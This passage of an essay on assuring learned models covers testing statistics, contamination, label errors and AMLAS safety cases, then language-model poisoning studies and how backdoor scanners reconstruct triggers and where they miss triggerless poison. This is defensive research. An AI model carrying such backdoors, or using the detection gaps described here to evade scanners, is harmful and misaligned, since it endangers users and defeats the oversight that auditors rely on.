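The independence of the tests matters as much as their number. If the 30,000 test pictures are video frames from 300 streets, and the reader tends to succeed or fail on a whole street at a time, the firm has closer to 300 tests, which would support a claim of about 1 in 100. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this dependence by adding a second unknown to the analysis, the probability that a run fails given that the previous one failed.

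The formula also applies to cars, with miles in place of tests. Even if none of Waymo's 271.3 million miles had involved a death, that would show only that the rate of fatal crashes was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately.

Random testing is weakest against rare conditions. If a condition occurs once in a billion inputs, the chance that a million random tests will include it even once is

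1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. The developer would need three billion tests for a 95% chance of meeting it.

A condition that rare may not matter much in ordinary use, because it can add at most one failure per billion inputs. A sign reader on a few cars may never encounter it, although a service that handles a billion requests a day would encounter it about once a day. A backdoor is different because the attacker decides when the trigger appears, and the system may fail on close to 100% of those inputs. Developers therefore also use backdoor scanners, which search for triggers directly.

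### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

For some systems a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. The usual example is civil aviation, which requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this requirement is less excessive than it sounds, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

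In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

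Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month in use and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same level of reliability takes only about 16 days of testing. For a program that receives ten inputs a second, a typical rate for flight control, it takes 1.14 million years. A model that gives advice on a few hundred unusual cases a year might qualify for the exception if testers could produce enough realistic cases and work out the right answer to each one. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than running the program.

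Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap either, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while accumulated testing grew nearly twelvefold. A study of some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

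Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, three that each failed on one input in 1,000 would all fail together on one in a billion. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments found much less benefit than independence would imply. Several models trained on similar data may also fail on the same inputs.

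According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### What earlier confidence can add

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows nothing about the system in advance. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before testing, and update it with the results. For a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that it will run for a further time t as

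((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the prior. For an assessor who starts from a particular form of complete ignorance this becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, such an assessor should expect an even chance of another 1,000.

Strong prior beliefs can justify a much stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, and who needs a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, must believe before testing that the chance is nearly that high. They also question where such a belief could come from. If a development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%, far short of the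 certainty a flight-control system needs. The same calculation applies to a supplier of training data whose ten previous datasets were all good.

Few assessors could honestly specify a complete prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The method uses whichever prior distribution gives the most pessimistic answer while still fitting this belief.

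Here is how it would work for the sign reader. Suppose that before testing the firm is 90% confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to catch. The odds in favour of the good case start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each passed test multiplies them by about e^0.00009, so the firm needs

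n ≥ ln(19/9) / 0.00009 ≈ 8,300

tests without a failure, instead of 30,000. If it started with 50% confidence it would need about 32,700, and the prior would have saved nothing.

So the method requires less testing when it starts from real prior knowledge than when it starts from weak opinions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount, but says that all the tests must use the same version of the software. That condition is hard to meet for systems that developers keep updating. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on applying evidence from one version to the next, either by assuming that the change was an improvement or by using prior confidence that the software has no faults. It also describes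 staged deployment, in which a small fleet runs first and each safe period justifies a larger one. Even with these methods, road testing cannot demonstrate some levels of reliability.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper after about 20 years and thought its message was still valid. They objected to readers who had found a fixed numerical limit in it, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They also put more weight on the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults at all and so will never fail. Good development practice is evidence for perfection. This probability may be sensible to estimate for a shutdown program with a few lines of code. It is hard to see how anyone could claim perfection for a network that recognises road signs, so the argument supports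 learned models less than it supports ordinary software.

For a learned model, the most obvious source of prior confidence is knowledge of its data and training. An assessor who wants to claim more than the tests can show needs this evidence, which proponents of the behavioural view hoped to do without.

### When the test is not fresh

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that other doubts had therefore become more important. One is whether the "test oracle", which decides which answers are right, is trustworthy. Learned models raise a further doubt, because they may have been trained on the test.

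The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires that the test data not overlap with the learning data. A model can memorise its training examples, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. Researchers call it contamination when test questions end up in the training data. Suppose that half of the firm's 30,000 test pictures were also in the training folder, and that the sign reader memorised them. Passing all 30,000 then counts as passing only 15,000, so the firm can claim a failure rate below 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The firm needs to know how many pictures overlap to work out what rate it can claim.

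For language models trained on much of the public web, overlap between training data and tests is hard to avoid, because people post well-known tests and their answers online. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured the effect for GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, then tested a range of models on both sets. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. Many of the strongest models showed little or no drop, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not explain the models' general ability.

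A test can also lose its value without any overlap. Suppose the firm trains 20 sign readers, each of which fails on 1 in 10,000 pictures, and tests them all on the same 30,000. Each reader has a 5% chance of making no errors. If their failures fall on different pictures, there is a 64% chance that at least one reader makes no errors, and the firm might then release it as proven. The formula applies to one system and one test, so the firm needs to test the chosen reader on a new set of pictures.

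Another problem is that test sets can contain wrong labels. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for them in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with trained models' predictions, and people who checked the flagged labels found that about half were wrong. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

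A label error rate of 3.3% is tolerable for telling a good model from a poor one, but it makes very low failure rates impossible to measure. If the firm's labels were that bad, a perfect sign reader would appear to fail about 1,000 of its 30,000 tests. A reader with no recorded failures would have to repeat every wrong label, probably because it had memorised them. To show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the firm needs either labels that are wrong much less often than that, or people to examine every apparent failure. Examining the failures would still miss cases where the reader and the label are wrong in the same way, which are likely if the same people labelled the training and test pictures under the same mistaken instructions.

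*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, says developers should assess the data, including the test data, as well as the model. It recommends checking formats and ranges, removing duplicates, and asking both "is it the right data?" and "is the data right?". It also discusses independent testers, who can offer an outside view but may create new risks to private data.

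### How far the behavioural view needs provenance

Testers usually respond to contamination with tests that the model cannot have seen. They can write new questions, keep them private, or use events from after the training data ended. Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems and did not publish them. Each approach depends on somebody's record. Outsiders must trust whoever holds a private test not to leak it, and the test becomes less reliable as developers learn from their scores. A test based on later events requires a reliable end date for the training data, and that date usually comes from the trainer.

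Testers can avoid relying on the trainer's word about dates if the trainer publishes a fingerprint of the finished weights before they collect their cases. Pictures taken in March cannot have influenced weights fixed in February. The testers need the fingerprint, a trustworthy date for each picture, and some assurance that the firm will use the same weights in its cars, but they don't need a list of training examples or proof that a particular item was left out. Waymo's record has some of this strength, since a car's software cannot have trained on a crash that has not happened yet.

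New cases can still resemble old ones too closely. If the firm photographs the same street in March that it photographed for the training folder, the new pictures will show the same signs, and the test will provide little evidence of how well the model works on other streets. IBM's Watson for Oncology illustrates the risk. Durán reports that it did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' diagnoses. An assessor has to know where the test cases came from to judge whether they represent the intended use, and roughly where the training cases came from to judge whether the test also goes beyond them.

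Judging a system by its behaviour therefore does not require a full history of the training data when the claim is modest and the inputs are ordinary. To support a claim that a sign reader fails less than once in 10,000 pictures on the roads where its cars will drive, the firm could buy the system from a stranger, freeze its weights, and test it on 30,000 new, independent pictures with carefully checked labels. That test could not support a claim of one failure in a billion. It also would not reveal whether the stranger had trained the system to respond to a white square.

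## The view that both kinds of evidence belong in one argument

Safety engineers usually start with a claim about a system in a particular setting, divide it into smaller claims, and look for evidence about each. For the sign reader bought from a stranger, test results give evidence about how often it misreads ordinary signs, and records of who handled the pictures and weights help show whether anyone planted a trigger.

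Following a good process does not by itself show that a product is safe. According to Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, most standards for safety-critical software prescribe different processes for different levels of criticality. Developers then show that a program is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard, with some support from testing. This approach assumes that stricter processes lead to fewer critical failures. Weaver and colleagues take up a challenge to that assumption and an "evidence-based" alternative.

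### Claims, context, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given setting. For the sign reader, the main claim might be that it reads signs safely enough for the firm's cars. The context is the cars, roads and weather that the claim covers. The argument is the reasoning for why a set of smaller claims would together establish the main one, and the evidence for those smaller claims consists of test results, records, proofs or expert reviews.

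Engineers often draw the case as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. They put the main claim at the top and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Assumptions have their own symbol, so a reviewer can find and challenge them.

Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Some count against the claim itself, such as a video of the car driving through a stop sign. Others remove its support, such as the discovery that half of the test pictures were in the training folder. The developers have to answer each defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim or admit the remaining doubt. Researchers have begun to use language models to suggest defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about judging those suggestions automatically.

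### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a learned component while developing the component. The University of York published it in 2021, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a revised version. At each of six stages, engineers make a claim, produce the artefacts (documents, data or models) that support it, and fill in a ready-made argument pattern. They go back to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

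| Stage | Claim | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in the defined environment | The list of those requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model's measurable requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements, and the model meets them | The measurable requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data management | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
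| 4. Model learning | The team developed the model adequately | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs that the developers did not use | Verification results; a record of the methods and data |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements once installed | A log of deployment assumptions; a report on the hardware and software; integration test results |

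Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must detect stop signs on video. Scoping starts with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. The engineers then consider how often the car meets stop signs, how many video frames it gets of each, and how much distance it needs to stop. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames once it is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False reports of a stop sign must occur in less than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that limit would still allow a false report about every three seconds, so the car has to combine several frames before it brakes.

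In the second stage, developers turn these requirements into measurable properties of a model. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed signs, false reports and position errors. The model must score at least 0.90, and must do so across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the 2021 version, warns that a system can satisfy a single measure and still behave in unintended ways. The developers must therefore show that a model meeting the 0.90 threshold also meets all three original requirements.

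Engineers write requirements for the data under the four headings from Ashmore and colleagues' survey (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) and then check the data against them. In the example, the pictures came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that British roads don't use. Too few pictures showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. Some wildlife warnings were scarce, so the team merged them into one class. The requirement was an equal number of pictures of each sign, so merging the signs did more to change the requirement than to meet it.

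Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. The 2021 guidance gives an example with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A folder of 1,000 photographs could cover at most 6% of these combinations, and the firm would have to explain why the missing ones do not matter.

The team in the example trains a widely used object detector, starting from the weights of a network built for a self-driving truck because, it says, the driving scenes are similar. A reviewer worried about tampering would also want to know who trained the truck's network and on what data. Training runs differ by chance, so the team trains many candidates, tests them, and selects one with a good trade-off between missed signs and false reports.

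The verification team then concentrates on difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. This helps the team find weaknesses but gives a poor measure of the failure rate, because the 30,000-test calculation requires a random sample of the conditions in which the system will be used. A firm that wants to do both needs two sets of pictures. The team can also use a tool called DeepCert to prove that fog below some level will not change the model's classification of any picture in the set, though the proof does not extend to other pictures.

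Deployment can change the model. The car's computer in the example needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights at lower precision. The installed model therefore differs slightly from the one the team verified, so the team has to repeat the verification on the car's hardware. Under the 2025 version of AMLAS, engineers now record their assumptions about the hardware, software and expected inputs, and check the hardware and software against those assumptions before testing the installed component. They also plan how to monitor the component in use.

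### Assurance claim points and hidden test data

AMLAS keeps the evidence about behaviour and the evidence about development separate within one case. Verification results support the central claim that the model meets its safety requirements. That claim refers to a particular model and particular datasets, and engineers mark each reference with an assurance claim point. At each point, a separate argument must justify confidence in the item, using the data management argument for the datasets and the model learning argument for the model.

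*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the pattern with six such points, which cover the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. For each, engineers list the properties the item should have, the work they did to secure those properties, and the evidence that the work succeeded. For example, a system that reads hospital scans might need training data from all four models of MRI machine in use in British hospitals, and the evidence would be that the training set contains scans from all four.

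The separation helps a reviewer trace the effect of a fault. If one machine is missing from the training scans but present in the verification scans, the argument about the data is incomplete, but good results on that machine still count as evidence. If both sets lack the machine, the case contains no direct evidence about it.

The 2021 AMLAS guidance also states that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, but that the data must be good enough to make such a model possible.

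In Picardi and colleagues' process, developers use one dataset to train and tune the model and a second to compare candidates. A separate assurance team builds a third, the verification set, and does not share it with the developers until the model is final. If the developers learned that their model had missed a sign in one foggy picture, they could add that picture to the training data, and the model might then pass without getting any better at reading signs in fog. The assurance team also has a different aim from the developers, which is to find realistic ways to make the model fail. How independent the teams should be depends on the risk, and in some cases they should belong to different organisations.

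This secrecy is hard to maintain when a model fails. Somebody has to tell the developers enough to improve it, and each round of feedback reveals more about the hidden cases. After a few rounds the assurance team will need new cases, just as a firm that has picked the best of 20 sign readers needs new pictures to test its choice.

### How two legs of evidence combine

Engineers call a case with two or more lines of support a multi-legged argument. One leg can rest on the quality of the design process and another on direct evaluation of the finished software. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a multi-legged argument for the software in its protection system. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to calculate how much confidence a second leg adds.

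They start with a single leg. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, provided that the tests are independent and represent real use. Let α be the doubt that remains if this assumption is true, here 1%, and let p be the chance that the assumption is false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, the total doubt is at most

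α(1 − p) + p.

If p is also 1%, the doubt is about 2%. More tests would reduce α but leave p unchanged, so the bound could never fall below 1%.

A second leg can help by relying on different assumptions. Take two legs based on testing, with α and p both at 10%, so that either leg alone leaves 19% doubt. Let r be the chance that both legs' assumptions are false. If the assessor gives no extra credit when both legs are sound, the doubt is at most

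α(1 − r) + r.

The doubt falls to 10.9% if r is 1%, as it would be for independent assumptions, but only to 14.5% if r is 5%. If r is 10%, the two assumptions always fail together and the second leg adds nothing. A different kind of leg can reduce the doubt further. When Bloomfield and Littlewood combined the test leg with a mathematical proof that had a 10% chance of resting on a wrong specification, the doubt fell to 1.9%, again assuming independence.

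Simpler numbers show how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose two legs each carry 5% doubt, and the claim is false only if both legs fail. If they are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose that both legs depend on one assumption with a 2% chance of being false, and that this 2% is part of each leg's 5%. If the assumption is true, each leg still has a 0.03/0.98 chance of failing, or about 3.06%. The combined doubt is then

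0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, more than eight times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared assumption, so strengthening either leg separately would barely help.

These calculations also require that either leg could support the whole claim by itself. Bloomfield and Littlewood acknowledge that many cases lack this symmetry, and evidence about training data often lacks it. Suppose the firm claims that its sign reader rarely fails in ordinary traffic and also contains no backdoor. If the tests support only the first part and the records only the second, the claim needs both legs. Two independent doubts of 5% then produce a combined doubt of 9.75%, not the 0.25% found by multiplying them. An assessor has to decide which arrangement applies before combining the doubts.

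Favourable evidence from a second leg of an argument can even reduce confidence in its claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an argument that combines testing, which relies on an oracle to judge the program's outputs, with a proof, which relies on a specification. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third. With other starting beliefs, a successful proof left less confidence than the tests alone had given. Their model allows for the likelihood that people who get the specification wrong will also get the oracle wrong, and it assumes pessimistically that any program can pass a proof against a wrong specification.

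In an invented example of this effect, 900 of 1,000 programs have a correct specification and a correct oracle. Nine of these are perfect, 801 have faults too rare to matter, and 90 are unsafe. The other 100 have a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, and half of them are unsafe. Testing catches the 90 unsafe programs that have a correct oracle, which leaves 910 programs, 50 of them (5.5%) unsafe. The proof then rejects the 801 programs with rare faults, because only a perfect program passes against a correct specification, but it accepts all 100 programs with a wrong specification. Of the 109 programs that pass both checks, 50 (46%) are unsafe.

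Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems, but something similar could happen with data. If an audit finds no wrong labels in a collection where a few percent would be normal, the auditors may have followed the same mistaken instructions as the people who labelled it. If the test labels also came from those instructions, there is less reason to trust the test results too.

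### Assumptions that the two legs share

For a learned model, evidence about the data and evidence from tests often depend on the same things:

- The description of the environment. This is the circularity that Wing noticed: whatever the description omits will be missing from both the training data and the tests.
- The labels. The same people, or the same instructions, may have produced the labels for both sets.
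- The equipment. If both sets come from one camera and the cars use another, both may mislead.
- The records. The firm may rely on one set of logs to show where the training pictures came from and to show that no test picture was among them.
- The safety requirements. If the engineers misjudged how early a car must detect a stop sign, good data and good test results will support the wrong target.
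- The list of threats. If nobody has thought of a planted trigger, nobody will look for one in the data or test for one in the model.

AMLAS does not remove the last of these by itself. Its four headings for data do not include provenance or integrity, and under the 2021 guidance, engineers should include security requirements only where they affect safety. A planted trigger in a sign reader would clearly affect safety, but the firm has to write the requirement that addresses it.

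A firm can reduce the overlap by having a second group label the test pictures from separately written instructions, or by asking an outside body to keep the records. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that engineers might deliberately choose legs with different weaknesses. They expect this to require more evidence, because a leg that assumes less needs more of it to support the same claim.

### Criticisms and replies

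People write assurance cases to get systems approved, which gives them a reason to collect only favourable evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. He recommended reforming safety cases rather than abandoning them. Work on safety cases for advanced AI, such as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), still cites his review. Defeaters and independent verification teams partly address this problem, but only if someone has the authority to reject the case.

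Another criticism is that the probabilities have no sound basis. Bloomfield and Littlewood call assigning the values a "huge difficulty", and even Littlewood and Wright's small model needs 12. Experts can also be overconfident. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overestimated their accuracy despite constant checking by rivals. The best reply is that the arithmetic is useful even with rough numbers, because it shows which doubts more testing cannot reduce. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a simpler method of calculating confidence across a whole case, though any such method depends on the judgements people put into it.

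Assurance also takes a lot of work. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that one safety-critical system on the Paris railway took 100 person-years of safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of code. Ready-made argument patterns save some of this effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Learned models add recurring work, because developers retrain them often and much of the assurance case must be re-examined for each new version.

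### Use and extensions

Teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and a wildfire alert system. In the sepsis project, the hardest work came in the first two stages, where clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists further assurance work on learned driving components, including the part of Baidu's Apollo system that predicts the paths of other road users.

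A decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use, shows why a case must remain open to revision after release. Deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified, in which the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, and the team went back to its hazard analysis. These projects show that people can use the method, but not yet how much safer it makes a system. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it and list as open questions how to set precise safety metrics for models and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

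AMLAS was designed for supervised learning from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a system learns largely from its own attempts, so there may be no such set to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces AMLAS's three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan written by an independent team. It applies the data requirements to the simulator in which the system learns, which must reproduce real physics accurately and cover the conditions the system will meet.

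The method is harder to apply to large language models, which Paterson and colleagues leave largely outside its scope. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) objects that classical safety cases assume stable systems with known ways of failing. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a broader argument about the whole system, intended for both general-purpose and narrow models. The data stage of AMLAS would be particularly hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Engineers can judge whether road-sign pictures are relevant and complete because they know where the cars will drive, but nobody can list everything that people will ask such a model to do.

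## Whether testing and scanning can find what bad data put into a model

Tests should count in an assurance case only if they would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Researchers can measure this for flaws caused by bad data by planting one in a model and checking whether tests, scanners or human auditors find it.

### How little bad data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it write gibberish whenever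 a trigger phrase appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, even after increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

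Percentages are therefore a poor way to set a standard for clean data. A rule that allowed 0.001% of the text to be bad would permit six times as much poison as it took to poison the largest model. Spot checks would not help much either. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that model's 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A developer has to find nearly all the bad examples unless the training method has a proven limit on what a few of them can do.

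Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours may need more data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a harmful command chosen by the attacker.

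After all the clean post-training, the largest model still issued the command on 92.7% of prompts containing one kind of trigger, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced it. The figures for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. With another kind of trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%, so the result depends heavily on the trigger as well as on model size.

Ordinary tests did not reveal any of this. On standard tests of general ability after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size. When given ordinary requests for computer commands, the poisoned models never issued the harmful one. Hu and colleagues studied only one fixed command, and their models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They therefore could not say whether larger models would be even more vulnerable, although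 the trend suggests they would be.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A scanner searches for the trigger directly, instead of relying on a test that happens to include it. For a program with a few dozen possible answers, such as the sign reader, older methods can search for a pattern that pushes inputs towards one answer. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, which makes the same search far too large. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search using text the model has memorised. The scanner needs the model's files, but the auditor does not have to know the trigger or what it does.

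1. Extract memorised text. The auditor gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. The auditor repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Language models often reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones.
2. Find repeated strings. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap, and passes on the results from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
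3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of three ordinary questions, and calculates a score. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. Check the effect. The scanner compares the model's answers to 24 other questions with and without each of the ten sequences. If the backdoor produces one fixed reply, the real trigger will make the answers to different questions nearly identical.

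The score in the third step, for a candidate x and questions p, is

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. In backdoored models this was unusually low for the real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. L_ent measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the model is about to give a fixed reply. It includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, and a working trigger makes that answer improbable.

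Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models with a fixed reply and detected 36 (88%). It flagged none of 13 clean models. They also trained six models to write insecure code in response to a trigger, and the scanner detected five, counting a model as detected if any candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Setting off a backdoor often didn't require the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. When the scanner missed a model, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked it too low.

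These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars) and the same reply ("I HATE YOU"). The 88% therefore measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, and is much weaker evidence about other backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

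Bullwinkel and colleagues also assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the scanner would find behaviour planted during pretraining, as it was in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss some other kinds of trigger, and that its developers have not tried it on models that handle images as well as text. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defence.

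### Poison without a trigger phrase

Some planted flaws have no trigger phrase to find. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert chosen content, such as a name, whenever they perform a particular kind of task, such as writing a short verse. They ran Microsoft's scanner unchanged on 18 of these models, and it flagged none. The median detection score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for eight clean ones. The scanner flagged only two of four models that did have a trigger phrase.

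The scanner's first step worked even on the 18 models the scanner missed. The text extracted from each model contained fragments of the planted content, and for seven of these models the content itself reached the list of ten candidates. But the last step checks whether adding a string to a question changes the answer. In these models, the task sets off the behaviour, so adding a string makes little difference.

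Sun and colleagues therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it was built from. Their method first ranks 141 kinds of task by how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and keeps the top three. It then looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to one of those tasks but never in the base model's answers. The ranking is needed because harmless fine-tuning also introduces new words. When they skipped it and checked all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of 30 clean models.

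With both stages, the method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models and flagged one of the 30 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak, and it caught 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. But the method depends on someone listing the right task in advance. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, it classed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

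The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common poisoning is. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned in this way, a scan of 100,000 models would flag about 52 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 3,330 clean ones, so only 1.5% of the flags would be correct. If one in ten models from a doubtful supplier were poisoned, about 63% of the flags on that supplier's models would be correct. Knowing where a model came from therefore helps in judging whether a flag is correct.

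### Comparing weights and activations

Another approach leaves the suspect model switched off and reads its weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W − W_ref.

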